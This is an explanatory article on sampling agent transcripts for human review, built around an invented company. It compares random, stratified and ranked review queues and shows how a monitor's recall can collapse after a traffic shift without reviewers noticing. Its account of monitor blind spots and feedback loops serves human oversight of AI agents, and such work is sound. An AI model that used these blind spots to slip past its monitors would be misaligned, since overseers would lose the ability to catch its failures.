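YouTube also reviews far more than most agent companies could. It reviews hundreds of thousands of views a quarter, and a simple random sample would need about 690,000 views for a margin that narrow. The invented company reads 13,000 transcripts in a quarter, which gives a margin of about 0.15 percentage points around 0.72%.

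### Is it worth the reading time?

The best argument for reading transcripts at random is that it can reveal failures nobody predicted. Suppose a new kind of failure occurs in 1,000 of the invented company's million weekly sessions. Even if the monitor gives all of them low scores, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of including at least one, rising to 86% over two weeks of sampling, though the reviewer still has to recognise the failure. If the failure occurs in only 100 sessions a week, the weekly chance falls to 10%, so random reading is a poor way to find rare, serious failures.

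The objection to a simple random sample is that it wastes reviewers' scarce time. Before the shift, reviewers would read about 360 transcripts for every failure they found, and after it about 140. Dobi and colleagues say that rare violations and costly labelling make representative studies slow, which is why Pinterest weights its samples towards risky content. The objection is right for engineers who need examples of a known fault.

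Targeted sampling is weaker for measuring the failure rate just after a traffic shift. Leipus (2026), in the master's thesis *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, simulated several sampling schemes with imperfect classifiers and reviewers. Targeted sampling could make estimates much less variable, but it could also bias them when the classifier's error rates or thresholds were poorly matched to the true rate of violations. A traffic shift can cause such a mismatch without anyone noticing. A simple random sample avoids this source of bias because it doesn't use the classifier.

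## When does sampling by group help?

A simple random sample leaves it to chance how many transcripts come from each kind of session, whereas stratified sampling fixes those numbers in advance. The team then combines the results according to each stratum's share of all sessions. If a stratum has share s and reviewers find f failures among n transcripts from it, the estimated failure rate for all traffic is

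R̂ = Σ s × f/n

where the sum runs over the strata. Within a stratum every transcript has the same chance of selection, so f/n is right on average, and so is the total. The chances can differ between strata, because weighting by share amounts to inverse-probability weighting.

The draw within each stratum must be random. If staff instead take whatever transcripts are at hand until they reach the stratum's target number, the inclusion probabilities are unknown. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of course notes, calls this method quota sampling.

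The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Variance = Σ s² × r(1 − r)/n

where r is the true failure rate in the stratum. *Stratification*, an online textbook chapter, adds a correction for strata that reviewers have largely read. The invented company can ignore it because its staff read less than 1% of any stratum.

### How many reviews for each task?

Proportional allocation gives each group the same share of the reviews as it has of the sessions. After the shift, the invented company would read 600 coding, 300 purchasing and 100 customer support transcripts. This cuts the variance of the estimate by only about 1% compared with a simple random sample. Proportional allocation removes only the variance that comes from differences between the groups' failure rates, and when failures are rare, nearly all the variance comes from differences between sessions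 within a group.

Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a given number of reviews by giving each stratum reviews in proportion to s × σ, where σ = √(r(1 − r)) is the standard deviation within the stratum. In the example, σ is 0.045 for coding, 0.099 for purchasing and 0.171 for customer support. The products s × σ are 0.0268, 0.0298 and 0.0171, so of 1,000 reviews, coding gets 364, purchasing 405 and customer support 231. Customer support sessions fail 15 times as often as coding sessions but get only about four times as many reviews per session, because σ grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate.

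| Allocation (invented company, after the shift) | Coding | Purchasing | Customer support | Standard error, all sessions | Standard error, customer support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0.27 points | 1.7 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.24 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 for each group, the rest proportional | 520 | 310 | 170 | 0.24 points | 1.3 points |
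| Neyman | 364 | 405 | 231 | 0.23 points | 1.1 points |

Neyman allocation has 23% less variance than proportional allocation here, a larger gain than the literature suggests. *Stratification* says the extra gain is generally small, which is why proportional allocation is more common in practice. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which combines human ratings with a language model's, found that uneven allocation saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews compared with a uniform rate, in a case where the model predicted human ratings well in one stratum and badly in another. Equal allocation does almost as well as Neyman in the table and requires no knowledge of failure rates, but it would waste reviews if the company had thirty groups, most of them tiny.

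Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the audit is supposed to find. If the team assumed that customer support fails as rarely as coding, it would read 439 coding, 488 purchasing and only 73 support transcripts. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be slightly larger than that of a simple random sample.

Some software estimates the spread from a model's labels instead. GLIDE, a library described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), offers a version of Neyman allocation that assigns more reviews where those labels vary most. If the monitor labeled every support session problem-free, those labels would not vary, and the formula would assign no reviews to customer support.

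The best number of transcripts to review from a stratum also depends on how long each takes to read, and is inversely proportional to the square root of that time. If support transcripts took four times as long to read as the others, the company should halve the ratio of support reviews to other reviews given in the table.

### Flagged and unflagged sessions

Grouping sessions by the monitor's verdict works better than grouping them by task. With recall at 70%, the 20,000 flagged sessions contain 5,040 of the 7,200 failures, a failure rate of about 25%. The 980,000 unflagged sessions contain the other 2,160, a rate of 0.22%. Neyman allocation assigns 159 reviews to flagged sessions and 841 to unflagged ones, which reduces the standard error to 0.17 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 2,400 reviews for the same precision.

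Unflagged transcripts get 84% of the reviews, even though failures are scarcest among them, because there are 49 times as many unflagged sessions as flagged ones. A small error in their failure rate, multiplied by 980,000, is a large error in the total. Each flagged transcript is still nine times as likely to be picked as an unflagged one, which matches the ratio of the groups' standard deviations. Reviewers would find about 40 failures among the flagged transcripts and two among the unflagged ones, so this sample also gives engineers six times as many examples as a simple random one. The gain in precision shrinks if recall falls.

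Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tried a similar approach on search results in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They wanted to estimate how well language models' judgements of documents' relevance to a query agreed with human ones. Of the features they tested alone, the model's own label best predicted its errors. In the best case, using it to form strata cut the number of human checks by 85% compared with simple random sampling, because the labels predicted the errors well. With proportional allocation, which Merlo and colleagues used, flagged and unflagged strata would reduce the invented company's variance by only 17%.

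Two unflagged failures are also too few to estimate recall precisely. If reviewers find 40 failures among the 159 flagged transcripts and two among the 841 unflagged ones, the estimated recall is 68%. It would be 81% with one unflagged failure and 59% with three. In about 16% of weeks, reviewers would find no unflagged failures, and the estimated recall would be 100%.

### Estimating what a content filter misses

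Social media platforms face a similar problem under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that accuracy should mean recall together with precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules. They built a crude keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million reader comments from news sites. Most of the comments were harmless, so the filter was nearly 95% accurate even though it removed very few comments and caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

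To estimate recall, a platform must estimate how many violations remain among the comments that the filter let through. In this dataset, 4.1% of those comments were violations. A simple random sample needed 2,247 labels to estimate that rate to within 20% of its value. Wei and colleagues trained a language model to score the remaining comments for toxicity and sorted them into eight strata of equal size. They labeled a pilot sample of 50 from each stratum to estimate σ, then divided the remaining labels among the strata roughly according to Neyman's formula. This method needed about 940 labels on average, 58% fewer than the simple random sample. With a much simpler classifier, based on single words, it still needed only 1,242.

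With perfect knowledge of the labels, the best strata and allocation would have needed only 353. No real audit can reach that figure because, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out, the labels needed to define those strata don't exist when the team draws the sample. The savings figure also excludes the 100,000 labelled comments set aside for training the classifier. An agent company whose monitor already scores every session would not need to label this training data.

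A pilot sample is less useful when failures are very rare. Wei and colleagues found that larger pilots helped in that case but more groups did not. If the invented company read 50 transcripts from each task as a pilot, it would have a 12% chance of finding no failures. Wei and colleagues' method adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each group so that none appears to have zero spread. If the company found no failures, all three groups would therefore look equally risky, and the method would give proportional allocation. Reviews from earlier weeks are a better guide for coding and purchasing, but not for a new task.

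Wei and colleagues also tried the method on real comments from six Reddit communities, using personal attacks as the violation. They trained the classifier on comments from a seventh community, so it was scoring unfamiliar discussions. They estimated from the pilot labels that stratified sampling would need fewer labels than random sampling in all six communities, ranging from 15% fewer in r/wow, a video game forum, to 42% fewer in r/pcmasterrace, a computer hardware forum. This is encouraging for audits after a shift, since even an imperfect classifier reduced the estimated number of labels needed.

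The recall figures from Reddit are much weaker evidence. They ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice, but Wei and colleagues could not see the removed comments and counted every removal as correct, which makes recall look too high. The published error margins are also implausibly narrow. In r/legaladvice, the estimate of 1.5% corresponds to six attacks in 400 pilot comments, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. For a simple random sample, the exact interval is about 0.6% to 3.2%, and stratification could not narrow it that much. The projected savings use the same small counts, so they are also rough.

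### Strata that are out of date

Suppose the company adds customer support, but its sampling software still has only two groups, coding and purchasing. Support sessions fit neither group, so the software leaves them off the sampling list, and the audit's estimate is about 0.47% instead of the correct 0.72%. Reviewing more transcripts would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. If the team also kept the old traffic shares as weights, the estimate would stay at 0.28%.

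Large platforms have gaps in their lists too. Meta acknowledged that its samples missed some languages and some parts of Facebook and Instagram. If a platform left out 10% of views, and the violation rate in those views was ten times as high as elsewhere, the true overall rate would be 1.9 times the reported one.

The simplest protection is a catch-all group for every session that fits no other group, including those the classifier can't place, so that each session has some chance of selection. At the invented company, this group would have been nearly empty before the shift and would have held 100,000 support sessions a week afterwards. It also needs a minimum number of reviews, because a team that has never seen these sessions can't know how often they fail. *Stratification* recommends splitting part of the review budget equally between the groups and the rest in proportion to their size,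 as in the third row of the table above.

The weights should come from the current week's logs. New shares can improve an estimate based on old reviews if the failure rates within groups have not changed. For the invented company, combining the old rates for coding and purchasing with the new shares gives 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.42%, plus a tenth of the customer support failure rate. Without any support reviews, the overall rate could be from 0.42% to 10.42%.

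A team that has already drawn a simple random sample can still use groups through post-stratification, which means sorting the transcripts into groups after the draw and weighting each group's failure rate by its known share of all transcripts. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 has one failure among 620 coding transcripts, three among 300 purchasing transcripts and three among 80 support transcripts. The raw failure rate is 0.70%. Weighting by the true shares gives 0.6 × 1/620 + 0.3 × 3/300 + 0.1 × 3/80, or 0.77%. The weighted rate is higher because the sample had too few support transcripts, which had the highest failure rate.

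On average, post-stratification improves precision only slightly, about as much as proportional allocation does. It is mainly useful for correcting an uneven sample, such as one in which reviewers finished too few of the long support transcripts. The correction works only if the transcripts they finished fail as often as the ones they skipped, and it can't estimate a failure rate for a group with no reviews.

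### When the classifier has drifted

Most companies would use a model to decide whether a session is coding, purchasing or customer support, and that model can misclassify sessions when traffic changes. Wei and colleagues note that a poor classifier makes a stratified estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This holds for the overall failure rate as long as every session belongs to a stratum and the team uses the same labels to draw the sample and to calculate each stratum's share of sessions.

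The failure rates within groups can be wrong if the classifier puts sessions in the wrong group. Suppose the invented company's classifier has never seen customer support and files half of those sessions under coding and half under purchasing. The coding group then has 650,000 sessions and 2,700 failures. Its failure rate appears to have risen from 0.2% to 0.42%, and the rate in purchasing from 1% to 1.29%. The overall estimate is still 0.72% on average, but Kitagawa's formula would attribute more than half of the rise to the agent getting worse at its old tasks, and engineers would look for a fault in the coding agent that doesn't exist.

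Reviewers will notice some of these mistakes. They can correct the label when reporting results by task, but they should not change the transcript's weight. Under the Neyman allocation in the table, each coding transcript stands for about 1,650 sessions and each support transcript for about 430. A support transcript misfiled in the coding stratum had the same chance of selection as a coding transcript, so it must count as 1,650 sessions. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of domain means from business surveys*, call such cases "stratum jumpers" and warn that they can make weights vary extremely, especially in groups with few observations. One failed support transcript misfiled this way would add 0.16 points to the estimated overall rate.

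Ignoring the selection weights is worse. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* (Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2021) examines a patient survey that used race and ethnicity from hospital records to form its strata. Only 53% of respondents recorded as Hispanic described themselves that way. In simulations based on these errors, the researchers drew equal numbers from five recorded groups. When the errors were related to the patients' answers, the 95% intervals from an unweighted analysis contained the true value as little as 13% of the time for one quantity. With the original selection weights, the intervals for every quantity contained it 92% to 95% of the time. An agent company should probably expect classification errors that are related to the outcome it measures, because a confused session may be both hard to classify and likely to fail.

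Changing the strata partway through an audit carries a similar risk. *Changing strata mid-stream* (2020) explains that dividing existing strata more finely is safe, but replacing them with unrelated ones may not be. For example, a team can safely split a catch-all stratum into customer support and everything else. But suppose the invented company reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts on Monday, then draws 800 more from all sessions so that the total is balanced by time of day. The sample still contains far too many flagged sessions, even though the balance across hours makes every transcript seem equally likely to have been selected. A plain average would give a failure rate of about 3.1%. The team can avoid this error by recording the inclusion probabilities from each draw.

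### Keeping the probabilities: Harness-Bench

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied stratified sampling to agent transcripts. The study compared seven harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, on 300 office and programming tasks. This produced 20,454 runs, too many to examine closely. For tasks that didn't involve images or other media, the researchers sampled 80 runs from each of the 70 model-harness pairings. Of these, 20 had earned full marks and 60 were spread as evenly as possible over three bands of lower scores. Within each band, they included at least two runs of every task type where that many existed. Two is the minimum for estimating the spread within a stratum.

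Fixed numbers like these give runs unequal chances of selection. A run with full marks had about a 20% chance in the most successful pairing, which had 98 such runs, and a 43% chance in the least successful, which had 47. Yao and colleagues recorded each run's stratum and chance of selection. They also excluded from their main percentages the extra runs they had added as matched comparisons or to cover missing tasks.

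They found faulty or missing checks of the agent's own work in 948 of the 5,600 sampled runs, or 17%, but warn that such counts are not weighted estimates of how common an error is across the benchmark. The saved probabilities would allow a weighted estimate, though any mistakes in the labels would affect the result. A language model assigned the labels, and two people independently checked 100 of the runs. A company could not apply the score bands directly to live sessions, because those don't come with a benchmark score between 0 and 1. The monitor's score is the nearest substitute, but unlike the benchmark's scores, it can become less reliable when the traffic shifts.

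## What do reviewers miss if they read only the riskiest transcripts?

A company can also skip sampling and have its staff work down a ranked list, starting with the transcripts that look most dangerous. Meta does this with posts, ranking them for human review by severity, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. Previously, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or harmless.

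Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, a paper on simulating Facebook's review queues, describe a measure called review value. It is the harm that a review prevents relative to the effort of doing it, and it depends on a post's predicted views, its severity and the time it takes to review. A simple version for agent transcripts would be

priority = probability of failure × severity × reach / reading time

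where reach is the number of people a failure would affect. Suppose one transcript has a 60% chance of containing a skipped confirmation that affected one customer, and another has a 5% chance of containing a wrong invoice sent to 200 customers. If the two errors are equally severe and the transcripts equally long, the scores are 0.6 and 10. Reviewers should read the second one first, even though it is probably fine.

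### The case for a ranked queue

If the invented company's monitor keeps its recall of 70% after the shift, reviewers who read 1,000 flagged transcripts will find about 252 failures, compared with 7 in a random sample of the same size. This assumes they read the flagged transcripts in no particular order, so they would find more with a good ranking. For a team that has to reverse wrong payments or warn customers, reading flagged transcripts is much more useful than random sampling.

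Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, tested a related approach on comments from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site ASKfm. They repeatedly trained a model on the labels collected so far and used it to choose the next batch for review. This cut the cost of finding 80% of the abusive comments by 20% to 55%. Every comment in the simulation already had a label, so they could tell when they had reached 80%. They note that a real project would have to use a random sample to estimate the share it had found.

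Even a ranked queue may be far too long to read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them.

### When the monitor's recall falls

Now suppose that recall falls to 30% after the shift. The monitor still flags 20,000 sessions a week.

| Invented company, per week | Before, recall 70% | After, recall 70% | After, recall 30% |
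| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All failures | 2,800 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Flagged failures | 1,960 | 5,040 | 2,160 |
| Failure share among flagged sessions | 9.8% | 25.2% | 10.8% |
| Missed failures | 840 | 2,160 | 5,040 |

Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged transcripts a week would find about 98 failures before the shift and 108 after it. This difference of about 1 percentage point is smaller than its standard error of 1.4 points, so they would have no reason to think anything had changed, even though the number of missed failures had risen sixfold. They would find many more failures in the queue only if the monitor kept working well.

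The reason is a simple identity. If the monitor flags a share f of all sessions, then

failure share among flagged sessions = recall × overall failure rate / f

The failure rate has risen to 2.6 times its old level and recall has fallen to 0.43 times its old level, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Reviewers can work out only the product of failure rate and recall from the queue. A failure share of 10.8% fits a recall of 30% with a failure rate of 0.72% as well as it fits a recall of 70% with a failure rate of 0.31%.

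Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful posts on its platform: the company finds them too late, they wait too long for review, reviewers make mistakes, or nobody detects or reports them. Records from a review queue can provide evidence of the first three but not the fourth, which Facebook says is sometimes a bigger cause than late removal.

The missed failures are unlikely to be a random sample. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models judging live transaction agents, distinguishes faults visible within one turn from those that depend on earlier turns. It argues that teams should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their reported quality figures, instead of printing it alongside them. The invented company would divide its 2,160 flagged failures by the recall of 30% to get 7,200, but it can't learn that recall from the queue.

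### How retraining can preserve the blind spot

Reviewers' verdicts often become training data for the monitor. Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), investigators check a small, fixed number of alerts each day, and their findings train part of the system that issues the next alerts. This creates a problem that Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), where people label only what the algorithm sends them.

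Suppose the hypothetical monitor catches 90% of coding failures, 34% of purchasing failures and 2% of customer support failures. Its overall recall would fall from 70% before the shift to 30% after it, even though it had not got worse at either of its old tasks. The 1,000 flagged transcripts that people read after the shift would include about 54 coding failures, 51 purchasing failures and 3 support failures. Support would account for 42% of all failures but less than 3% of those available to train the next monitor.

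Treating every unflagged transcript as a harmless example would be worse, because it would add 2,940 failed support sessions, mislabeled as harmless, to the monitor's training data each week.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves that this kind of loop can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are. In its model, police go where past records show crime, and the crimes they discover there go into the records. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it. User complaints would probably help an agent company in the same limited way.

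Pinterest ran into a milder version of this problem with its recommendations. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how engineers trained a new ranking model on users' responses to images that the existing model had ranked highly. The new model could not beat the old one, even with more recent data. The engineers suspected that this feedback loop was the cause, so they began showing randomly chosen images in a small share of requests to collect training data that the old model had not influenced. An agent company could have people read some randomly chosen transcripts, which would not change what users see.

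### Meta's bandit

Meta tried to make its review queue adapt as violations changed. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combined many risk models. Some were trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others were simple rules that searched for particular phrases. The models' scores were not comparable, and a model that was reliable one month could be unreliable the next.

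The system used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options using information about each one, and learns only from the options it chooses. Here, choosing a post means sending it to a reviewer.

1. It divides each risk model's scores into ranges. For each range, it estimates a slope, which converts the score into an expected severity. The slope comes from posts that people have already reviewed:

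   slope = Σ(score × severity) / Σ(score²)

2. It adds a bonus for uncertainty:

   bonus = σ × √(log(1/δ) / Σ(score²))

Here σ measures how much the verdicts vary around the estimate, and δ is the accepted chance that the true slope exceeds the estimate plus the bonus. Reviewing four times as many posts with similar scores would halve the bonus.

3. For every model, it multiplies the post's score by the slope plus the bonus. The highest result is the post's predicted severity.

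4. After people review more posts, it updates the slopes and bonuses. Older verdicts count for less, and the system updates every five minutes.

Meta then ordered the queue by how fast each post's expected harm was growing, so that posts about to spread widely came first.

The bonus lets reviewers test a new risk model. After the final of the European football championship, users sent racist messages to Black players using emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly added a model that looked for these emojis in posts about football. Such a model starts with a large bonus because reviewers have read few of the posts it flags, and the bonus moves those posts up the queue. If reviewers find that most of them are harmless, the slope and the bonus shrink and the posts move down again.

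Meta compared the bandit with its previous ranking system in August 2021, using more than two million review jobs. The bandit raised Meta's main measure of effectiveness by 13%, though the size of the gain is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Meta would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to match that gain with the old system. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events, so the test left out some of the places where content may have been changing fastest.

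The measure, integrity value, adds up a score for the posts sent to human review:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from being ignored. A violating post that never reaches a reviewer doesn't affect the total, so the measure can rise while the platform misses more violations. If all failures at the invented company were equally severe and had equal reach, a measure of this kind would rise by 10% after the shift, from 98 failures found to 108, even though recall fell to 30%.

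The bandit has a similar limit because it ranks only content that at least one risk model has flagged. If the company already had a detector for customer support failures, the bandit would quickly shift reviewers towards support transcripts, but someone would have to know what those failures look like before writing the detector.

Lykouris and Weng also object that a bonus of this kind favours posts that might be harmful now but doesn't account for how much a label would improve later decisions. Their alternative reserves a separate place in the queue for posts whose labels would be especially useful for learning, and holds at most one there at a time so that they don't crowd out other work. It did better than the bonus-only approach in their proofs and simulations, but they did not test it on a live platform.

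Meta has since moved much of this work to AI. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company wants AI to do more than 90% of review for some formats by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports employees' complaints that the AI systems miss nuance and remove acceptable posts. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The 10% figure doesn't show how many violations both people and AI miss.

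### Signals: choosing transcripts by simple rules

A ranked queue doesn't need a language model as its monitor. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) ranks agent transcripts using rules that take little compute and look for signs of trouble or success. Some rules search the conversation for corrections, repeated answers, thanks or requests to "talk to a human". Others search the tool calls for failed actions and loops.

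The rules were tested on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. Random sampling, a filter for runs with at least ten user messages, and the signals each picked 100 runs from the same pool. Three annotators then read all 300 runs in shuffled order, without knowing which method had picked each one. A run counted as informative if at least two annotators judged that it contained enough evidence for a developer to form a plausible idea of how to improve the agent.

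| Method (100 runs each) | Judged informative | 95% interval | Failed runs in the sample | Informative among successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 54% | 44–64% | 37 | 41% |
| Length filter | 74% | 64–82% | 70 | 50% |
| Signals | 82% | 73–89% | 52 | 67% |

Signals have a clear advantage over random sampling, but their eight-point lead over the length filter could easily be chance (p = 0.232), and they take more work to build. The better argument for signals is that they found useful material, such as a policy violation, in runs where the agent completed its task. When Chen and colleagues adjusted all three samples to the same mix of failed and successful runs, the signals scored 78% and the length filter 63%.

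However, the "informative" label covers inefficient tool use and a few examples of good work, so an informative run is not necessarily harmful. A team looking for failed runs would have done better with the length filter, which picked 70 of them, compared with 52 for the signals. The annotators also often disagreed about which runs were informative. Their agreement was 0.477 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Individual annotators labeled between 57% and 74% of the runs informative.

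The results may not carry over to live traffic. The users were simulated, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real users may show frustration or satisfaction differently. More than a third of the randomly chosen runs failed, whereas fewer than one in a hundred sessions fail at the invented company. The study also did not test a traffic shift, and its rules would not catch a fluent, friendly answer that is wrong. All three authors work for DigitalOcean, which sells infrastructure for running agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

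### Reading the pile that nobody flagged

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court orders a company to hand over every relevant document from a huge collection. Software ranks the documents, people read from the top, and at some point they stop. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the part that nobody has reviewed. An elusion test estimates it from a random sample of that part. Recall is then

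recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion × number of unreviewed documents)

For an agent company, the unflagged transcripts correspond to the documents a legal team hasn't reviewed. Suppose the invented company uses one week's review capacity after the shift to read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts. If recall is 30%, reviewers will find about five failures, which implies about 4,900 among the 980,000 unflagged sessions. A legal team usually knows how many relevant documents it has found because people have read them all, but this company has read only some of its flagged transcripts. Its figure of 2,160 flagged failures is an estimate from the previous week, when 10.8% of the 1,000 flagged transcripts reviewed were failures.

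The estimated recall is therefore 2,160 / (2,160 + 4,900), or 31%. The exact interval for five failures in 1,000 gives a range from about 16% to 58%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the flagged count. That range is wide, but it excludes 70%. Reviewers could not have ruled out 70% by reading flagged transcripts for another week. If recall had stayed at 70%, they would have found about two failures among the unflagged transcripts and 252 among the flagged ones, giving an estimate of 72% with a range from 42% to 96%.

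The test is weaker when failures are rarer. Before the shift, a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain no failures in about 42% of weeks, and in those weeks the formula would give a recall of 100%.

Legal teams have often trusted such samples too much. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, the sample size that estimates elusion to within two percentage points. At the invented company, two points of the unflagged pile would be 19,600 sessions, nearly three times the total number of failures. The margin is narrower when failures are rare, but it would still be almost 3,000 sessions. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size estimate recall only coarsely. They may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

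Elusion tests can also be biased. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, studied barristers reviewing documents for a lawsuit over a defunct Irish insurance company. It compared the elusion test with a broader check that also counted reviewers' mistakes. When the original reviewers did the elusion test for a commercial tool, it gave a higher recall than the broader check in five of six categories, including one where the figures were 91% for the elusion test and 59% for the broader check. Harbison and colleagues argue that reviewers apply a stricter standard of relevance in an elusion test because finding few relevant documents makes their earlier work look good. Two of them developed a competing tool, so they aren't neutral, but the incentive they describe is plausible. An agent company can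 reduce this bias by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the monitor's scores from reviewers, much as Chen and colleagues hid their sampling methods.

The test also misses relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 reviewers used ranking software to review a collection of 45,004 documents. The elusion test found nothing relevant in the discard pile and gave a recall of 100%. An expert's blind review of 1,000 documents drawn from the whole collection put recall at 64%. That estimate is based on only 73 relevant documents and has a margin of error of about 11 points, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the software was then trained on those mistakes.

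*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article for legal document specialists, describes two American cases in which judges rejected plans to sample only the unread pile. The judges also required samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised the plaintiffs in both cases. In a patent dispute summarised by the law firm Sidley, the elusion test itself covered documents that reviewers had rejected. An agent company could do the equivalent by having someone reread a few of the flagged transcripts that reviewers had cleared. Otherwise, a failure that a reviewer overlooked would be missing from both parts of the recall formula.

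Individual failures found among unflagged transcripts can also show what needs fixing. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a content triage system at Pinterest, sorts missed cases by cause, including badly calibrated scores, model perception errors and ambiguous policies. At the invented company, a failed support session that scored just below the alert threshold might call for a lower threshold. If the session's risk score was near zero, the monitor probably needs new training examples. If reviewers can't agree whether the agent broke a rule, the company should rewrite the rule first.

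## How can a sample that favours risky transcripts still give a true failure rate?

The invented company can pick flagged transcripts far more often than unflagged ones and still estimate the failure rate of all its traffic, as long as it records how much more often it picks them. Under the Neyman allocation for 70% recall, 159 of its 1,000 reviews go to the 20,000 flagged transcripts and 841 to the 980,000 unflagged ones. A flagged transcript then has about a 1 in 126 chance of being selected, and an unflagged one about 1 in 1,165. Inverse-probability weighting counts each failure found in a flagged transcript as 126 failures and each one found in an unflagged transcript as 1,165.

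### Why the weights work

Suppose an agent handles three sessions in a day, A, B and C, and a reviewer has time to read one. A and C are failures and B is fine, though nobody knows this yet. The monitor gave A the highest score and C the lowest, so the company sets the chance of selection at 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The estimated number of failures is one divided by the selected transcript's chance of selection if that transcript is a failure, and zero if it is fine.

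| Session | Failure? | Chance of selection | Estimate if selected | Chance × estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| B | no | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| C | yes | 20% | 5 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 2, the true number of failures, so the estimate is right on average. Different chances of selection would give the same total, because each failure's weight cancels out its chance.

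The general proof is just as short. Let π be a session's inclusion probability, let y be 1 if the session is a failure and 0 if not, and let I be 1 if reviewers read it and 0 if not. The estimated number of failures is

F̂ = Σ I × y/π

where the sum runs over all sessions. The average value of I is π, so each session contributes y on average and the total is the true number of failures. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, start from the weight instead. For an unbiased estimate, a session's weight must average 1 over all possible samples. It is w with probability π and zero otherwise, so πw = 1 and w = 1/π.

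This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, introduced in the 1952 paper *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for samples in which the computer can draw the same session more than once. It averages y/p over the n draws, where p is the chance of picking that session on any single draw. Penn State's course lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* explains that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator works with or without repeated draws. When a company reads one session in a thousand, repeats are so rare that the two estimators give almost the same answer.

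An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value on any given day. In the three-session example, the estimate is 2, 0 or 5, with a standard error of 1.7. Giving each session an equal chance of selection would have reduced the standard error to 1.4, so the monitor's low score for C made the estimate less precise. If the monitor had scored both failures, A and C, highly enough to give each a 45% chance, the standard error would have been 0.7.

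In a fable statisticians tell, a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh an elephant of average size and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they give that elephant a 99 in 100 chance of being picked and each of the others a 1 in 4,900 chance. The draw picks the average-sized elephant. The unbiased estimate divides its weight by its 0.99 chance of selection, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant.

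A company that reads almost only flagged transcripts has a similar problem. Suppose the monitor's recall has fallen to 30% and staff read 990 flagged transcripts and 10 unflagged ones each week. In about 95% of weeks, they find no failures among the unflagged ones, and the estimated failure rate is about 0.22%. In most of the other weeks they find one, which counts as 98,000 failures and raises the estimate to about 10%. The long-run average is the true rate, 0.72%, but no single week's estimate is close to it.

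### Sessions with no chance of selection

If a company reads only flagged transcripts, the others have no chance of being selected, so even with correct weights it estimates only the rate of flagged failures. At the invented company with 30% recall, flagged failures make up 0.22% of sessions.

Sessions without a risk score can drop out of the sample in the same way. A monitor might fail on a very long transcript, or it might not yet receive sessions from a new product. If the sampling program picks sessions in proportion to their scores and treats a missing score as zero, reviewers will never see these sessions, so the program should give them a stand-in score above zero.

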